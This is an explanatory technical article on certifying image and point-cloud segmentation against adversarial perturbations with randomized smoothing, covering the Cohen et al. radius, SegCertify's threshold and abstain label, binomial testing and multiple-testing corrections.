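# Certifying image and point-cloud segmentation with randomized smoothing, and the multiple-testing problem

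## Segmentation, adversarial perturbations and smoothing for a single label

Semantic segmentation assigns each pixel of an image a class from a fixed list, such as road, car, pedestrian or sky. Part segmentation does the same for three-dimensional shapes. It takes a cloud of points from an object's surface and labels each point with the part it lies on, such as the leg or seat of a chair. Neural networks do both tasks well, with applications including autonomous driving and medical imaging. However, someone who can change the input very slightly can change the labels a great deal. Randomized smoothing is a way of proving, up to a stated chance of error, that no change below a stated size alters a given label. It began with classifiers that give one label to a whole image, where the mathematics is easiest to follow.

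### The task, the datasets and the measures

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, write both tasks as one function. An input x has N components. A component is one pixel or one point, and normally it consists of three numbers: the red, green and blue values of a pixel, or the three coordinates of a point. The network f takes all N components and returns N classes,

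f : (ℝ³)ᴺ → 𝒴ᴺ,

where 𝒴 is the set of classes and fᵢ(x) is the class of component i. Note that fᵢ depends on the whole of x and not just on the i-th pixel. Modern segmentation networks use context from all over the image, so a change in one corner can alter a label in another.

Most of the experiments on certified segmentation use three datasets. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) presents street scenes recorded from a moving car in 50 cities, mostly German. Annotators labelled 5,000 of the images in fine detail, spending more than an hour and a half on each, with 30 classes, of which 19 count in the evaluation. When different annotators labelled 30 of the images again, the two versions agreed on 96% of pixels, so the ground truth is itself slightly uncertain. Each Cityscapes image is 1024 × 2048 pixels, so it has 2,097,152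 components. Pascal Context has more varied images, with 59 foreground classes and one background class; Fischer and colleagues resize them to 480 × 480 pixels. *ShapeNet* (Chang, Funkhouser and colleagues, 2015) describes a repository of computer-aided design models of objects. Its part-segmentation task covers 16 object categories with 50 part labels, and each input is a cloud of 2,048 points.

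The simplest score is accuracy, the share of components with the right label. It flatters a network that gets the large regions right. Take an image of 100 pixels, 95 of them road and 5 of them pedestrian, and a network that answers "road" everywhere. Its accuracy is 95%. The usual remedy is the intersection over union, which for one class is

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts the pixels that the network correctly gives that class, FP those that it wrongly gives the class, and FN those of the class that it misses. In the example road scores 0.95 and pedestrian scores 0. The mean over classes, mIoU, is 0.475.

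Not all papers compute mIoU the same way. Cordts and colleagues add up the three counts over the whole test set before dividing, and they warn that the result still favours objects that cover a large area. Fischer and colleagues compute the ratio for each image and class separately and then average.

### Adversarial perturbations, and what surviving an attack proves

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to the input that makes the model's output wrong. For segmentation, Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, write the attacker's problem as

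maximise Σₐ L(f(x + δ)ₐ, yₐ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where a runs over the pixels, y holds the true labels and L is a loss that grows as the output at pixel a gets worse. The norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single colour value.

Very small perturbations can make a segmentation network mislabel most pixels. In experiments on PASCAL VOC, a standard set of labelled photographs, an ordinary network labelled 93.4% of pixels correctly. Attacks with ε = 0.5/255 reduced that to 31.1%, and attacks with ε = 1/255 reduced it to 4.9%. A change of 1/255 is one step on the scale on which an image file stores each colour. Attackers can also target a single class. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation* (2017) showed perturbations that hide almost all pixels of a chosen class while leaving the others nearly unchanged. Hiding the class "pedestrian" in this way would produce a plausible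 segmentation of a street with no people in it.

Training on attacked images is the natural defence, but it protects segmentation models less well than it seemed to for some years. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, retested it with ten attacks, keeping the most successful attack for each image. Cityscapes models trained with the published recipes, which use half attacked and half clean images, labelled about 92% of pixels correctly on clean images but at most 0.04% under attack with ε = 8/255. Models trained only on attacked images labelled between 48% and 70% of pixels correctly under attack, but their accuracy on clean images fell to about 84% and their clean mIoU roughly halved.

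Croce and colleagues attribute the favourable results of earlier tests to the attacks used. An attack on segmentation has to flip more than 100,000 labels at once, and with the usual cross-entropy loss, the pixels that are already misclassified contribute the largest gradients. The attack therefore mostly increases the loss on those pixels and leaves the correctly classified ones unchanged.

Accuracy under the best known attack is only an upper bound on the accuracy that would survive every attack, and a stronger attack can lower it. A certificate gives a lower bound by proving that no δ in a stated set changes the label. For randomized smoothing with Gaussian noise, this set is a ball in the Euclidean norm ‖δ‖₂, the square root of the sum of all squared changes over the whole input. The attacks above are measured in ‖δ‖∞, and sizes in the two norms are not interchangeable.

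A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, but the prediction can still be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a classifier that returns the same class with probability 0.75 for every input. Every input gets a certificate, yet the classifier is useless. Likewise, an image that someone has already attacked can have a valid certificate for the wrong class.

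### Randomized smoothing

Earlier work had proposed randomized smoothing with weaker guarantees. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the tight one that later work builds on. Start with any classifier f, the base model. The smoothed model g is

g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + η) = c), where η ~ N(0, σ²I).

The smoothed classifier adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ (the noise level) to every input value, runs the base model on the result, and returns the class that is most likely over all possible draws of the noise. The probability of that class is pA, the top-class probability, and the probability of the runner-up is pB.

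An arbitrarily small perturbation δ can flip the base model's answer at x, but the probability pA changes only slightly when δ is small compared with σ. This is because pA is an average over noisy inputs, and such a δ shifts their distribution by a small fraction of its width, so the distributions around x and x + δ mostly overlap.

To turn this into a number one needs Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution: Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 comes out at or below z. Its inverse Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into a distance. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.75) is about 0.67, Φ⁻¹(0.9) about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) about 2.33. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues is that g(x + δ) = g(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

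R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The exact values of pA and pB are unknown, but the theorem still holds with a lower bound in place of pA and an upper bound in place of pB. It assumes nothing about f, which can be a network of any architecture and can even be random.

The runner-up cannot have more than the probability left over, so pB ≤ 1 − pA. Putting 1 − pA in its place, and using Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), gives the short form

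R = σΦ⁻¹(pA).

The short form certifies a smaller radius than the full formula when several classes share the remaining probability. With σ = 0.25, pA = 0.90 and pB = 0.04, the full formula certifies a radius of 0.38 and the short form 0.32. With pA = 0.45 and pB = 0.30, the full formula certifies 0.05, but the short form certifies nothing because it requires pA to be above one half. Cohen and colleagues use the short form anyway because they observed that the remaining probability typically goes to a single runner-up. The segmentation methods also use the short form, with a fixed threshold τ in place of pA.

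In both formulas the certified radius grows with σ, but a larger σ also lowers pA because the noise destroys more of the image.

### Why the bound holds

Suppose we know only that f returns class A with probability pA on noisy copies of x, and an adversary then moves the input to x + δ. In the proof, we find the function that, among all those consistent with this fact, has the lowest probability of returning A on noisy copies of x + δ.

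Compare the two noise clouds at a point z. The density of the new cloud divided by that of the old one is

exp( (δᵀ(z − x) − ‖δ‖²/2) / σ² ),

and this depends on z only through how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. The worst f should return A on a region that has probability pA under the old cloud and as little as possible under the new one. To build the region, take first the points where the ratio is lowest, and go on adding points in order of the ratio until the old probability reaches pA. Points with a low ratio lie behind x, on the side facing away from δ. So the region is everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and the worst-case base model is a linear classifier. (That this way of filling the region is optimal is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in the theory of statistical tests.)

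The rest is one-dimensional. Along the direction of δ the noise is a normal variable with standard deviation σ, so the half-space has probability pA exactly when its boundary lies a distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) beyond x. Moving the centre of the cloud by ‖δ‖ towards the boundary leaves a distance of σΦ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖. For the linear classifier the probability of A is now Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), and any other f does at least as well:

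P(f(x + δ + η) = A) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This shift bound gives more information than the radius, because it bounds the probability at every perturbation length. With σ = 0.25 and pA = 0.90, a perturbation of length 0.1 leaves a probability of at least 0.81, one of length 0.2 at least 0.68, and one of length 0.3 at least 0.53. At about 0.32 the bound reaches one half and the certificate ends. Requiring the bound to exceed one half gives ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(pA), the short form of the radius. For the full form, the same argument shows that the runner-up's probability rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ), and R is the length at which the two bounds meet.

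The theorem is tight in the sense that nobody can prove a larger ball from the known probabilities alone, because the linear classifier fits them. The certified radius may still be very conservative for a particular network. Cohen and colleagues construct a one-dimensional base model that returns class −1 on an interval around zero and class 1 outside it, with the interval just narrow enough that class 1 is slightly more likely under noise centered at zero. Moving away from zero in either direction only makes class 1 more likely, so the smoothed model returns class 1 everywhere. Yet pA at zero is barely above one half, and a suitable choice of interval makes the certified radius there arbitrarily small.

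### The CERTIFY procedure

For a neural network there is no practical way to compute pA exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling, with a procedure they call CERTIFY:

1. Draw n₀ noisy copies of x, run the base model on each, and take the most frequent class as a guess ĉ.
2. Draw n fresh noisy copies and count how many times, k, the base model returns ĉ.
3. From k and n compute a lower bound L on the probability of ĉ that is valid with confidence 1 − α.
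4. If L is above one half, return the class ĉ and the radius σΦ⁻¹(L). Otherwise abstain, that is, return no class.

In their experiments n₀ is 100, n is 100,000 and the failure probability α is 0.001.

The second step uses fresh samples because a class that came first in one batch did so partly by luck, and counting it again in the same batch would overstate its probability. A wrong guess in the first step does little harm, because L will normally not exceed one half for a class that is not the top class, and the procedure then abstains.

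The lower bound in the third step is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. It is the value L that solves

P(Binomial(n, L) ≥ k) = α.

If the true probability were below L, a count of k or more would occur with probability less than α. When all n samples agree, k = n and the equation becomes Lⁿ = α, so L = α^(1/n).

As an example take σ = 0.25, α = 0.001 and n = 100, and suppose that the first batch suggests "car" and the base model returns "car" on 90 of the 100 fresh copies. The observed share is 0.90, which on its face would give a radius of 0.32. The Clopper–Pearson bound is L = 0.775, and the radius CERTIFY returns is 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.775) ≈ 0.19. Had the count been 60, L would have come out at about 0.44 and the procedure would have abstained, even though "car" may well be the top class. More samples narrow the gap:

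| Fresh samples n | L, 90% return the class | Radius | L, all return the class | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.775 | 0.19 | 0.933 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.867 | 0.28 | 0.993 | 0.62 |
| 100,000 | 0.897 | 0.32 | 0.99993 | 0.95 |

With 90% agreement, the radius rises slowly to 0.32 as the number of samples grows and then levels off, as it should. With full agreement, it has no upper limit but grows very slowly. A base model that returned the same class on every possible input should have an infinite radius, but Cohen and colleagues point out that even then, certifying a radius of 4σ takes on the order of 100,000 samples.

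### A statistical guarantee, and why it scales

With probability at least 1 − α, CERTIFY either abstains or returns a class and radius that are correct for the smoothed model. This probability is over the noise draws and doesn't depend on how likely or clever an attack is. Unless the samples are extremely unrepresentative, L is a valid bound and the label holds against every perturbation inside the radius, including those from attacks not yet invented. At α = 0.001 the risk for one label is small, but the risks add up over the two million labels of a Cityscapes image, so segmentation needs a correction for the number of tests.

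Sampling also creates a second problem. The guarantee applies to the ideal smoothed model, but whoever receives the perturbed image has to estimate that model's answer from a finite number of samples. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker can choose a δ just inside the radius that leaves the top class's probability barely above one half. The sampled prediction will then rarely be wrong but will often abstain, which may be enough for an attacker who only wants the system to stop answering.

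Accepting this uncertainty lets the method handle networks that exact verification cannot. An exact verifier reasons about the network itself, typically with a solver for logical or integer constraints, and decides whether any perturbation in the set changes the output. When Cohen and colleagues wrote, no exact verifier had handled networks with more than about 100,000 activations. Looser methods carry bounds on the activations through the network layer by layer. According to Cullen and colleagues, these methods need more time and memory as the model grows, restrict its architecture and require changes to its training. Other methods limit how fast the network's output can change anywhere, so that a certificate takes little computation. Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models*, object that this constraint reduces accuracy too much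 and that such networks do not scale to Cityscapes or Pascal Context. Researchers have applied deterministic verification to segmentation, but only with small models, as Fischer and colleagues note.

Smoothing avoids all this because it uses only the outputs of f. It has to run the network many times, but the runs can go in parallel. On ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark, Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one image with 100,000 samples on a single graphics card. The only real requirement is that the network work on noisy images. Ordinary training sets don't contain such images, so they add Gaussian noise to the training images.

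They score the result by certified accuracy at a radius r, which is the share of test images for which the procedure returns the correct class together with a radius of at least r. For segmentation, it is the share of components that are both certified and correctly labelled, so abstentions count against it just as mistakes do. A classifier that always gives the same answer scores poorly on this measure, because most of its certificates are for wrong labels. On ImageNet, the model with σ = 0.25 classified 67% of images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5. With σ = 1.0, certificates reached radius 3.0, but only for 12% of images, and plain accuracy fell to 44%.

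## A confidence threshold and an abstain label for each pixel

The theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies to a model that returns one class per input. A segmentation model returns N classes, and a single perturbation can affect all of them at once. Fischer and colleagues first extend the theorem in two direct ways, JointClass and IndivClass, but both fail if even one component is unstable under noise. Fischer and colleagues therefore let the smoothed model abstain on unstable components.

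### JointClass and IndivClass

JointClass treats the whole label map as one class. With 19 classes and the 2,097,152 pixels of a Cityscapes image, the number of possible maps has about 2.7 million digits. But the formula for the certified radius does not depend on the number of classes, so CERTIFY can still run as before, with whole maps in place of single classes. There is only one test, so the failure probability α needs no adjustment.

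JointClass counts two maps as the same class only if they agree on every component. A map can therefore never be more probable than its least stable label, and it is usually much less probable. If the base model gives each pixel of a Cityscapes image its usual class with probability 0.999999, independently of the other pixels, it returns the complete usual map on only 12% of the noisy copies, and JointClass abstains. In real images, errors in neighbouring pixels tend to occur together, which makes complete agreement more likely, but still no more likely than the least stable pixel's label.

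IndivClass certifies each of the N components separately, giving each a class and a radius. One pass of the network over a noisy copy yields a sample for every component, so this takes no more network runs than certifying one label with the same number of samples. Each certificate holds inside its own ball around x, so all of them hold inside the smallest ball, and IndivClass reports that ball's radius for the image. Because IndivClass makes N tests, each needs a stricter significance level than α for all the certificates to hold together.

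### One unstable component is enough

In a three-pixel image with σ = 0.25 and top-class probabilities of 0.99, 0.80 and 0.60, the pixels have individual certified radii of 0.58, 0.21 and 0.06. IndivClass certifies the image only up to the smallest radius, 0.06, and would certify nothing if the third probability were below one half. JointClass uses the probability of the whole map, which is at most 0.60. If the errors are independent, this probability is 0.99 × 0.80 × 0.60 ≈ 0.48, which is below one half, so JointClass abstains.

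A large image will nearly always contain a pixel like the third one, for example on the edge between two objects. The network's predictions for such a pixel may still be informative. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing*, found that unstable pixels often fluctuate between related classes, such as car and truck. Both direct methods still count a switch between related classes as a disagreement.

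Fischer and colleagues study the effect in a simulation with N = 100 components. The base model misclassifies each component with probability γ, except for one component with an error rate of 5γ. They set α = 0.001 and the confidence threshold τ = 0.75. They run the simulation with n₀ = n = 100 samples and again with n₀ = n = 1,000.

The behaviour follows from this set-up with a little arithmetic. Assume independent errors, hold every method to the radius that τ = 0.75 gives, and divide α equally among the 100 tests wherever there are 100 tests. A component then passes if the base model returns its class on at least 93 of 100 fresh copies, or on about 81% of 1,000. The expected results are:

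| γ | Copies with the full map correct | IndivClass certifies the image, n = 100 | Same, n = 1,000 | Components passing individually, n = 100 | Same, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 35% | 87% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 0.02 | 12% | 19% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| 0.03 | 4% | under 1% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 0.5% | 0% | 0% | 86% | 99% |

JointClass fails once γ passes about 0.003, however many samples it uses, because it needs a full-map probability above 0.75. With 1,000 samples, IndivClass does well only while the bad component's top-class probability is clearly above the threshold τ = 0.75. At γ = 0.04 that probability is 0.80, but the component reaches the required count only about a quarter of the time. At γ = 0.05 the probability is exactly 0.75, while the other 99 components still have a top-class probability of 0.95. From that point on, IndivClass cannot certify the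 image with any number of samples. A method that tests each component separately would abstain only on the bad one and on any others that a sample of 100 is too small to confirm.

### The thresholded model and its radius

To make this possible, Fischer and colleagues change the model that they certify. Write gᵢ(x) for the class that the base model returns most often for component i under noise. The thresholded model gᵢ^τ uses a fixed τ of at least one half and below one:

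gᵢ^τ(x) = c if P(fᵢ(x + η) = c) > τ for some class c, and ∅ otherwise.

At most one class can have a probability above τ, so the definition is unambiguous. Laousy and colleagues summarize the change as replacing the condition p > ½ with p > τ. (The formula as printed in the original paper lacks the "= c" inside the probability. The conference slides include it.)

The radius comes from the shift bound for a single label. Suppose component i has received class c, so its top-class probability pA is above τ. After a perturbation δ the probability of c is at least

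Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ) > Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

The right-hand side is at least one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is no larger than

R = σΦ⁻¹(τ).

R depends only on σ and τ, so it is the same for every labelled component. Certifying many components together does not weaken the guarantee, because the bound holds for each labelled component and every δ inside the ball, and therefore for all of them under the same δ. Certifying many labels requires a correction for the number of tests only when sampling has to establish which components are above τ.

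The radius grows with both settings:

| τ | R at σ = 0.25 | R at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| 0.99 | 0.58 | 1.16 |

At τ = 0.5, the certified radius is zero. In the three-pixel example, τ = 0.75 labels the pixels with probabilities 0.99 and 0.80 and abstains on the one with 0.60. The certified radius is then 0.17, compared with 0.06 for IndivClass. Raising τ to 0.90 increases the radius to 0.32, but only the pixel with probability 0.99 is still labeled.

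Raising either τ or σ can increase the radius R. A higher τ requires more agreement under the same noise, while a higher σ gives the network a noisier image. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) quotes abstention rates for Cityscapes from Anani and colleagues. With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, the thresholded model abstained on 7% of pixels. Raising τ to 0.95 increased R from 0.17 to 0.41 and abstention to 12%. Doubling σ instead increased R only to 0.34 and abstention to 26%. Raising τ therefore gave a larger radius with less abstention for this network, but I would not expect that for every network.

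The definition applies to any set of pixel classes, not only objects in a scene. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) apply it to attribution maps, which score how much each pixel contributed to a classifier's decision. They label the top K% of pixels 1 and the rest 0, then treat the result as a segmentation. Each pixel is then certified as important, certified as unimportant, or given the abstain label ∅.

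### What a single radius gives up

At σ = 0.25, a pixel with a top-class probability of 0.999 has an individual radius of 0.77. With τ = 0.75, the certificate gives it a radius of 0.17, the same as a pixel with a probability of 0.76. The first pixel's label is safe against a perturbation of length 0.5, but the certificate does not show this.

Fixing the threshold τ in advance means that each component needs only one yes-or-no test, whether its top-class probability is above τ, and the standard corrections for simultaneous tests apply to tests of this form. The result, that these labels are stable up to R, is also easy to state. The theorem would also allow reporting a separate radius for every component, which IndivClass already computes before it takes the minimum.

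What separate radii are good for can be seen in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, where Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) certify without smoothing. They build networks whose output can change at most L times as fast as the input. For perturbations measured in the Euclidean norm, a correctly labelled pixel then has a radius of at least

(score of the top class − score of the runner-up) / (√2 L),

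and a pixel with the wrong label has radius zero. To bound the damage from an attack of size ε, they sort the pixels from the smallest radius to the largest and add up the squares of the radii until the sum would exceed ε². The number of pixels counted by then is the most that the attack can make wrong. The squares add up because changing the scores of different pixels uses up different coordinates of the output.

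This gives a lower bound on accuracy for every ε, and the bound falls gradually as ε grows. It also shows how large an attack must be to push accuracy below a chosen level. With a single threshold, the guaranteed accuracy is the same for every attack size up to R, and there is no guarantee beyond R. One can repeat the certification with another τ, but each run still only separates the components above the threshold from the rest.

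### What the guarantee fixes

Theorem 5.1 of Fischer and colleagues covers the set Iₓ of components that have a label at x. In its printed form the theorem equates two outputs of the thresholded model:

gᵢ^τ(x + δ) = gᵢ^τ(x) for every i in Iₓ and every δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R.

The shift bound proves less than this claim, which the conference slides also make and both papers by Anani and colleagues repeat without qualification. The bound keeps the probability of class c at x + δ above one half, which makes c the majority class there. But the thresholded model returns c at that point only if the probability is above τ.

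Take τ = 0.75 and a pixel with pA = 0.76. Φ⁻¹(0.76) is about 0.706 and Φ⁻¹(0.75) about 0.674, so at ‖δ‖₂ = R the bound on the probability is

Φ(0.706 − 0.674) ≈ 0.513.

Class c still has the majority, but 0.513 is well below 0.75, so the thresholded model may abstain. This can actually occur, because the linear base model from the proof attains the bound exactly. For that base model with σ = 0.25, abstention begins at a perturbation of length 0.008, less than a twentieth of the certified radius of 0.17.

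For the printed equality to hold throughout the ball, the probability has to start high enough to lose Φ⁻¹(τ) on the Φ⁻¹ scale and still be at τ. This means

pA ≥ Φ(2Φ⁻¹(τ)),

which for τ = 0.75 is about 0.911. The requirement climbs quickly, to 0.995 at τ = 0.90 and 0.9995 at τ = 0.95. A component between τ and this value has a valid certificate for its majority class, but not for a repeat of the thresholded output. A particular network may of course lose much less probability than the worst case, in which case the label survives anyway. The certificate simply cannot promise it.

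Hashemi and colleagues first state the guarantee as the smoothed model's label staying the same inside the ball, which is correct if "label" means the majority label. Their later restatement, in terms of the base model, requires a probability of at least τ at every point within σΦ⁻¹(τ) of x. The pixel with pA = 0.76 is also a counterexample to this second version.

The statement that does follow from the bound is

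gᵢ(x + δ) = gᵢ^τ(x) for every i in Iₓ and every δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R,

with the ordinary majority model g on the left. For the thresholded model it follows that a labelled component either keeps its label or turns into ∅. It cannot switch to another class, since c already has more than half of the probability and any other class would need more than τ.

Anyone who needs the label itself to persist can use two thresholds. Certify only components with a top-class probability above τ₁, and on later inputs accept any class with a probability above a lower τ₂. By the same bound the label then survives every perturbation shorter than

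σ(Φ⁻¹(τ₁) − Φ⁻¹(τ₂)).

With σ = 0.25, τ₁ = 0.95 and τ₂ = 0.75, the radius is 0.24. Setting τ₂ to 0.5 gives R, the radius for the majority label, which is 0.41.

The difference matters if abstention is harmful. An attacker who wants a driving system to miss the road may only need it to output ∅ over a large patch. Against a single label, such an attack relies on the limited number of samples. With the threshold, more samples do not help, because the true probability at x + δ is below τ and the model is right to abstain.

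### Certifying an image that may already be attacked

So far x has been the clean image and x + δ the attacked one. This fits a benchmark, where researchers have the clean image and ask what a future attack could do to it. The opening illustration in Fischer and colleagues' paper, for example, shows the base model's labels for an attacked image beside a certified segmentation that they computed from the clean image. A deployed system receives only an image z, with no indication of whether it is the clean image x or an attacked version of x.

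The guarantee works in this direction too. Cohen and colleagues mention a more general result, published by others after their own, from which their theorem also follows. For any class c, let

s(x) = Φ⁻¹(P(fᵢ(x + η) = c)).

The values of s at two inputs a distance d apart differ by at most d/σ, regardless of which input is the clean one.

Suppose the thresholded model labels a component of z as c. Then s(z) is above Φ⁻¹(τ). If the clean image x lies within R of z, s(x) can be lower than s(z) by at most Φ⁻¹(τ), so s(x) is above zero and c has a probability above one half at x. This means c is the smoothed model's majority label on the clean image, and the attack did not produce it. For example, if τ = 0.75 and the probability of "road" at some pixel of z is 0.80, the probability of "road" at that pixel is between 0.57 and 0.94 on any clean image within R.

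This also determines what can happen to components on which the thresholded model abstains at x, which are outside Iₓ and so not covered by Theorem 5.1. An attack within R may well push such a component above τ, but the only label it can then receive is the one that already had the majority at x. If no class had more than half of the probability there, the component stays at ∅. An attacker limited to R can therefore remove or add labels, but every label that the thresholded model returns on z matches the smoothed model's majority class on the clean image. With sampling, this holds simultaneously for all labels of one image with probability at least 1 − α, provided the tests include the right multiple-testing correction.

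The defender has to assume the bound on the attack, since the distance between z and x can't be determined from z alone. A certified label may still be wrong. If the smoothed model labels a pedestrian as road with probability 0.95 on the clean image, it can certify "road" there and on many attacked versions of the image. On a test set, we can find the mistake by comparing the label with the ground truth. In use there is no ground truth, so we can't tell a wrong certified label from a correct one.

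## The SegCertify algorithm and its test on one pixel

SegCertify, the algorithm of Fischer and colleagues, uses a limited number of noisy runs to decide which components have a top-class probability above τ, and abstains on the others.

### The steps

The inputs are the base model f, the image x, the noise level σ, the threshold τ, the sample sizes n₀ and n, and the failure probability α. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

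1. Run the base model on n₀ noisy copies of x and count, for every component, how often each class comes up.
2. Run it on n fresh noisy copies and count again.
3. For each component i, take the most frequent class in the first batch as the guess ĉᵢ.
4. Let kᵢ be the number of fresh runs that gave component i the class ĉᵢ.
5. Compute from kᵢ, n and τ a p-value, which is small when the count would be surprising for a class with probability τ or less.
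6. Pass all N p-values and α to a correction for multiple tests (Bonferroni's or Holm's), which decides which of them are small enough.
7. Return ĉᵢ for the components that passed, ∅ for the rest, and the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(τ).

For their image experiments, Fischer and colleagues set n₀ = 10 and α = 0.001, with n = 100 at τ = 0.75. Because all pixels share the same noisy copies, certifying an image takes 110 network runs regardless of the number of pixels. Sharing the copies also means that the counts of different pixels are not independent. This does not affect the test on a single pixel, which only needs the n runs to be independent of each other, but the correction in step 6 must remain valid under this dependence.

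### The binomial test

Suppose the guessed class for one pixel is "road", and let p be the probability that the base model returns "road" there under noise. SegCertify tests the null hypothesis p ≤ τ against the alternative p > τ. It returns the label if it rejects the null hypothesis and abstains otherwise.

The number of fresh runs that return "road" follows a binomial distribution with n trials and success probability p. If the observed count is k, the p-value is

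pv = P(Binomial(n, τ) ≥ k).

This is the probability of a count at least as high as the observed one if p were exactly τ. A smaller p would make such a count less likely, so p = τ is the hardest case to rule out. The test is one-sided because only a high count is evidence that p exceeds τ.

With n = 100 and τ = 0.75, the p-value for 100 agreeing runs is 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹³. For 98 agreeing runs we also have to add the outcomes with one or two disagreements:

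0.75¹⁰⁰ × (1 + 100/3 + 4950/9) ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Lower counts give much weaker evidence:

| Agreeing runs out of 100 | p-value |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 98 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 89 | 0.0004 |
| 88 | 0.00103 |
| 80 | 0.15 |

If this were the only pixel, the rule would be to return the label when the p-value is at most α. At α = 0.001, this requires at least 89 agreeing runs, and 88 is just short. A count of 80 is above the 75% threshold but isn't enough, because a pixel whose true share is exactly 75% reaches 80 or more about one time in seven. For a whole image, the multiple-testing correction requires much smaller p-values.

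### Two kinds of error

A type I error occurs when the algorithm labels a pixel where the guessed class's probability under noise does not exceed τ. The certificate for that pixel is then unfounded, although the label might still be stable. A type II error occurs when the algorithm abstains on a pixel where that probability does exceed τ, which loses information but does not produce an unfounded certificate.

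The test limits type I errors to a chosen level and accepts whatever type II errors result. There can be many. At α = 0.001, τ = 0.75 and n = 100, and with a correct guess, the chance that a single pixel gets its label is:

| True top-class probability | Chance of a label |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% |
| 0.85 | 16% |
| 0.90 | 70% |
| 0.95 | 99.6% |

The thresholded model would label all four pixels. Increasing the number of runs to n = 1,000 helps, with the pixel at 0.80 getting its label roughly three times in four.

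SegCertify cannot label any pixel if n is too small for the chosen τ and α. Even when all n runs agree, the p-value is only as low as τⁿ, so the pixel gets no label if τⁿ is above α. For a single test at α = 0.001, the minimum n is 25 at τ = 0.75, 66 at τ = 0.90, 135 at τ = 0.95 and 688 at τ = 0.99.

### Why the guess has its own samples

As in CERTIFY, SegCertify guesses the class from a separate set of samples, because choosing and testing a class on the same samples would overstate its count. How much this matters depends on τ. If τ = 0.5 and a pixel is split evenly between two classes, either class may reach the cutoff by chance, so choosing the more frequent class after counting doubles the probability of a type I error.

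At τ = 0.75 the inflation would be negligible, because at most one class can have a probability near 0.75, and a class at 0.25 has no realistic chance of appearing in 89 of 100 runs. But a separate batch makes the test exact for every τ and requires only ten runs at n₀ = 10. Using separate batches remains standard practice. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which applies smoothing to perceptual hashes (fingerprints for recognising known images), draws the two batches independently. Anani and colleagues also use the first batch to decide how coarse a class to test at each pixel, and they keep those samples out of the test for the same reason.

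Ten runs will sometimes give a wrong guess, but the algorithm then abstains and practically never certifies a false label. Suppose "road" has probability 0.80 at a pixel and "sidewalk" has 0.20. If ties break at random, "sidewalk" wins the first batch about 2% of the time. It then appears in about 20 of the 100 fresh runs, so the algorithm abstains. A false certificate would require "sidewalk" to appear in at least 89 of them, which has a probability far below 10⁻⁴⁰.

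Few labels are lost this way. A pixel whose top class has probability 0.80 would almost always fail the test with n = 100 anyway. At 0.95, the test nearly always succeeds, and the guess is wrong for about one pixel in 30,000. That would be about 70 pixels in a Cityscapes image if every pixel were at 0.95.

The small number of test runs, n, explains most of the abstentions in Fischer and colleagues' simulation with 100 components and n₀ = n = 100, although they name wrong guesses as the main cause. At the highest error rate they try, 99 of the components have a top-class probability of 0.90. A guess from 100 runs is wrong for such a component with probability below 10⁻²², but the component gets the 93 agreeing runs it needs to pass the test only 21% of the time. Their follow-up experiment raises n₀ and n together to 1,000, so it can't separate the two causes, but the increase in n removes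 most of the abstentions.

### Testing a threshold or estimating a radius

A simple way to certify segmentation would be to run CERTIFY on every pixel and require its lower bound L on the top-class probability to be above τ instead of one half.

For a single pixel, this gives the same decisions as the binomial test, so the test gets no more evidence from the same runs. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) defines the Clopper–Pearson bound by inverting the binomial tail, so L is at least τ exactly when the p-value is at most α.

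Fixing τ helps when there are many pixels. A stricter test level shortens every pixel's estimated radius. At σ = 0.25, a pixel on which all 100 runs agree has an estimated radius of 0.38 at level 0.001 but only 0.22 at level 10⁻⁹. With τ fixed at 0.75, the radius is 0.17 at either level, and this pixel passes the test at both.

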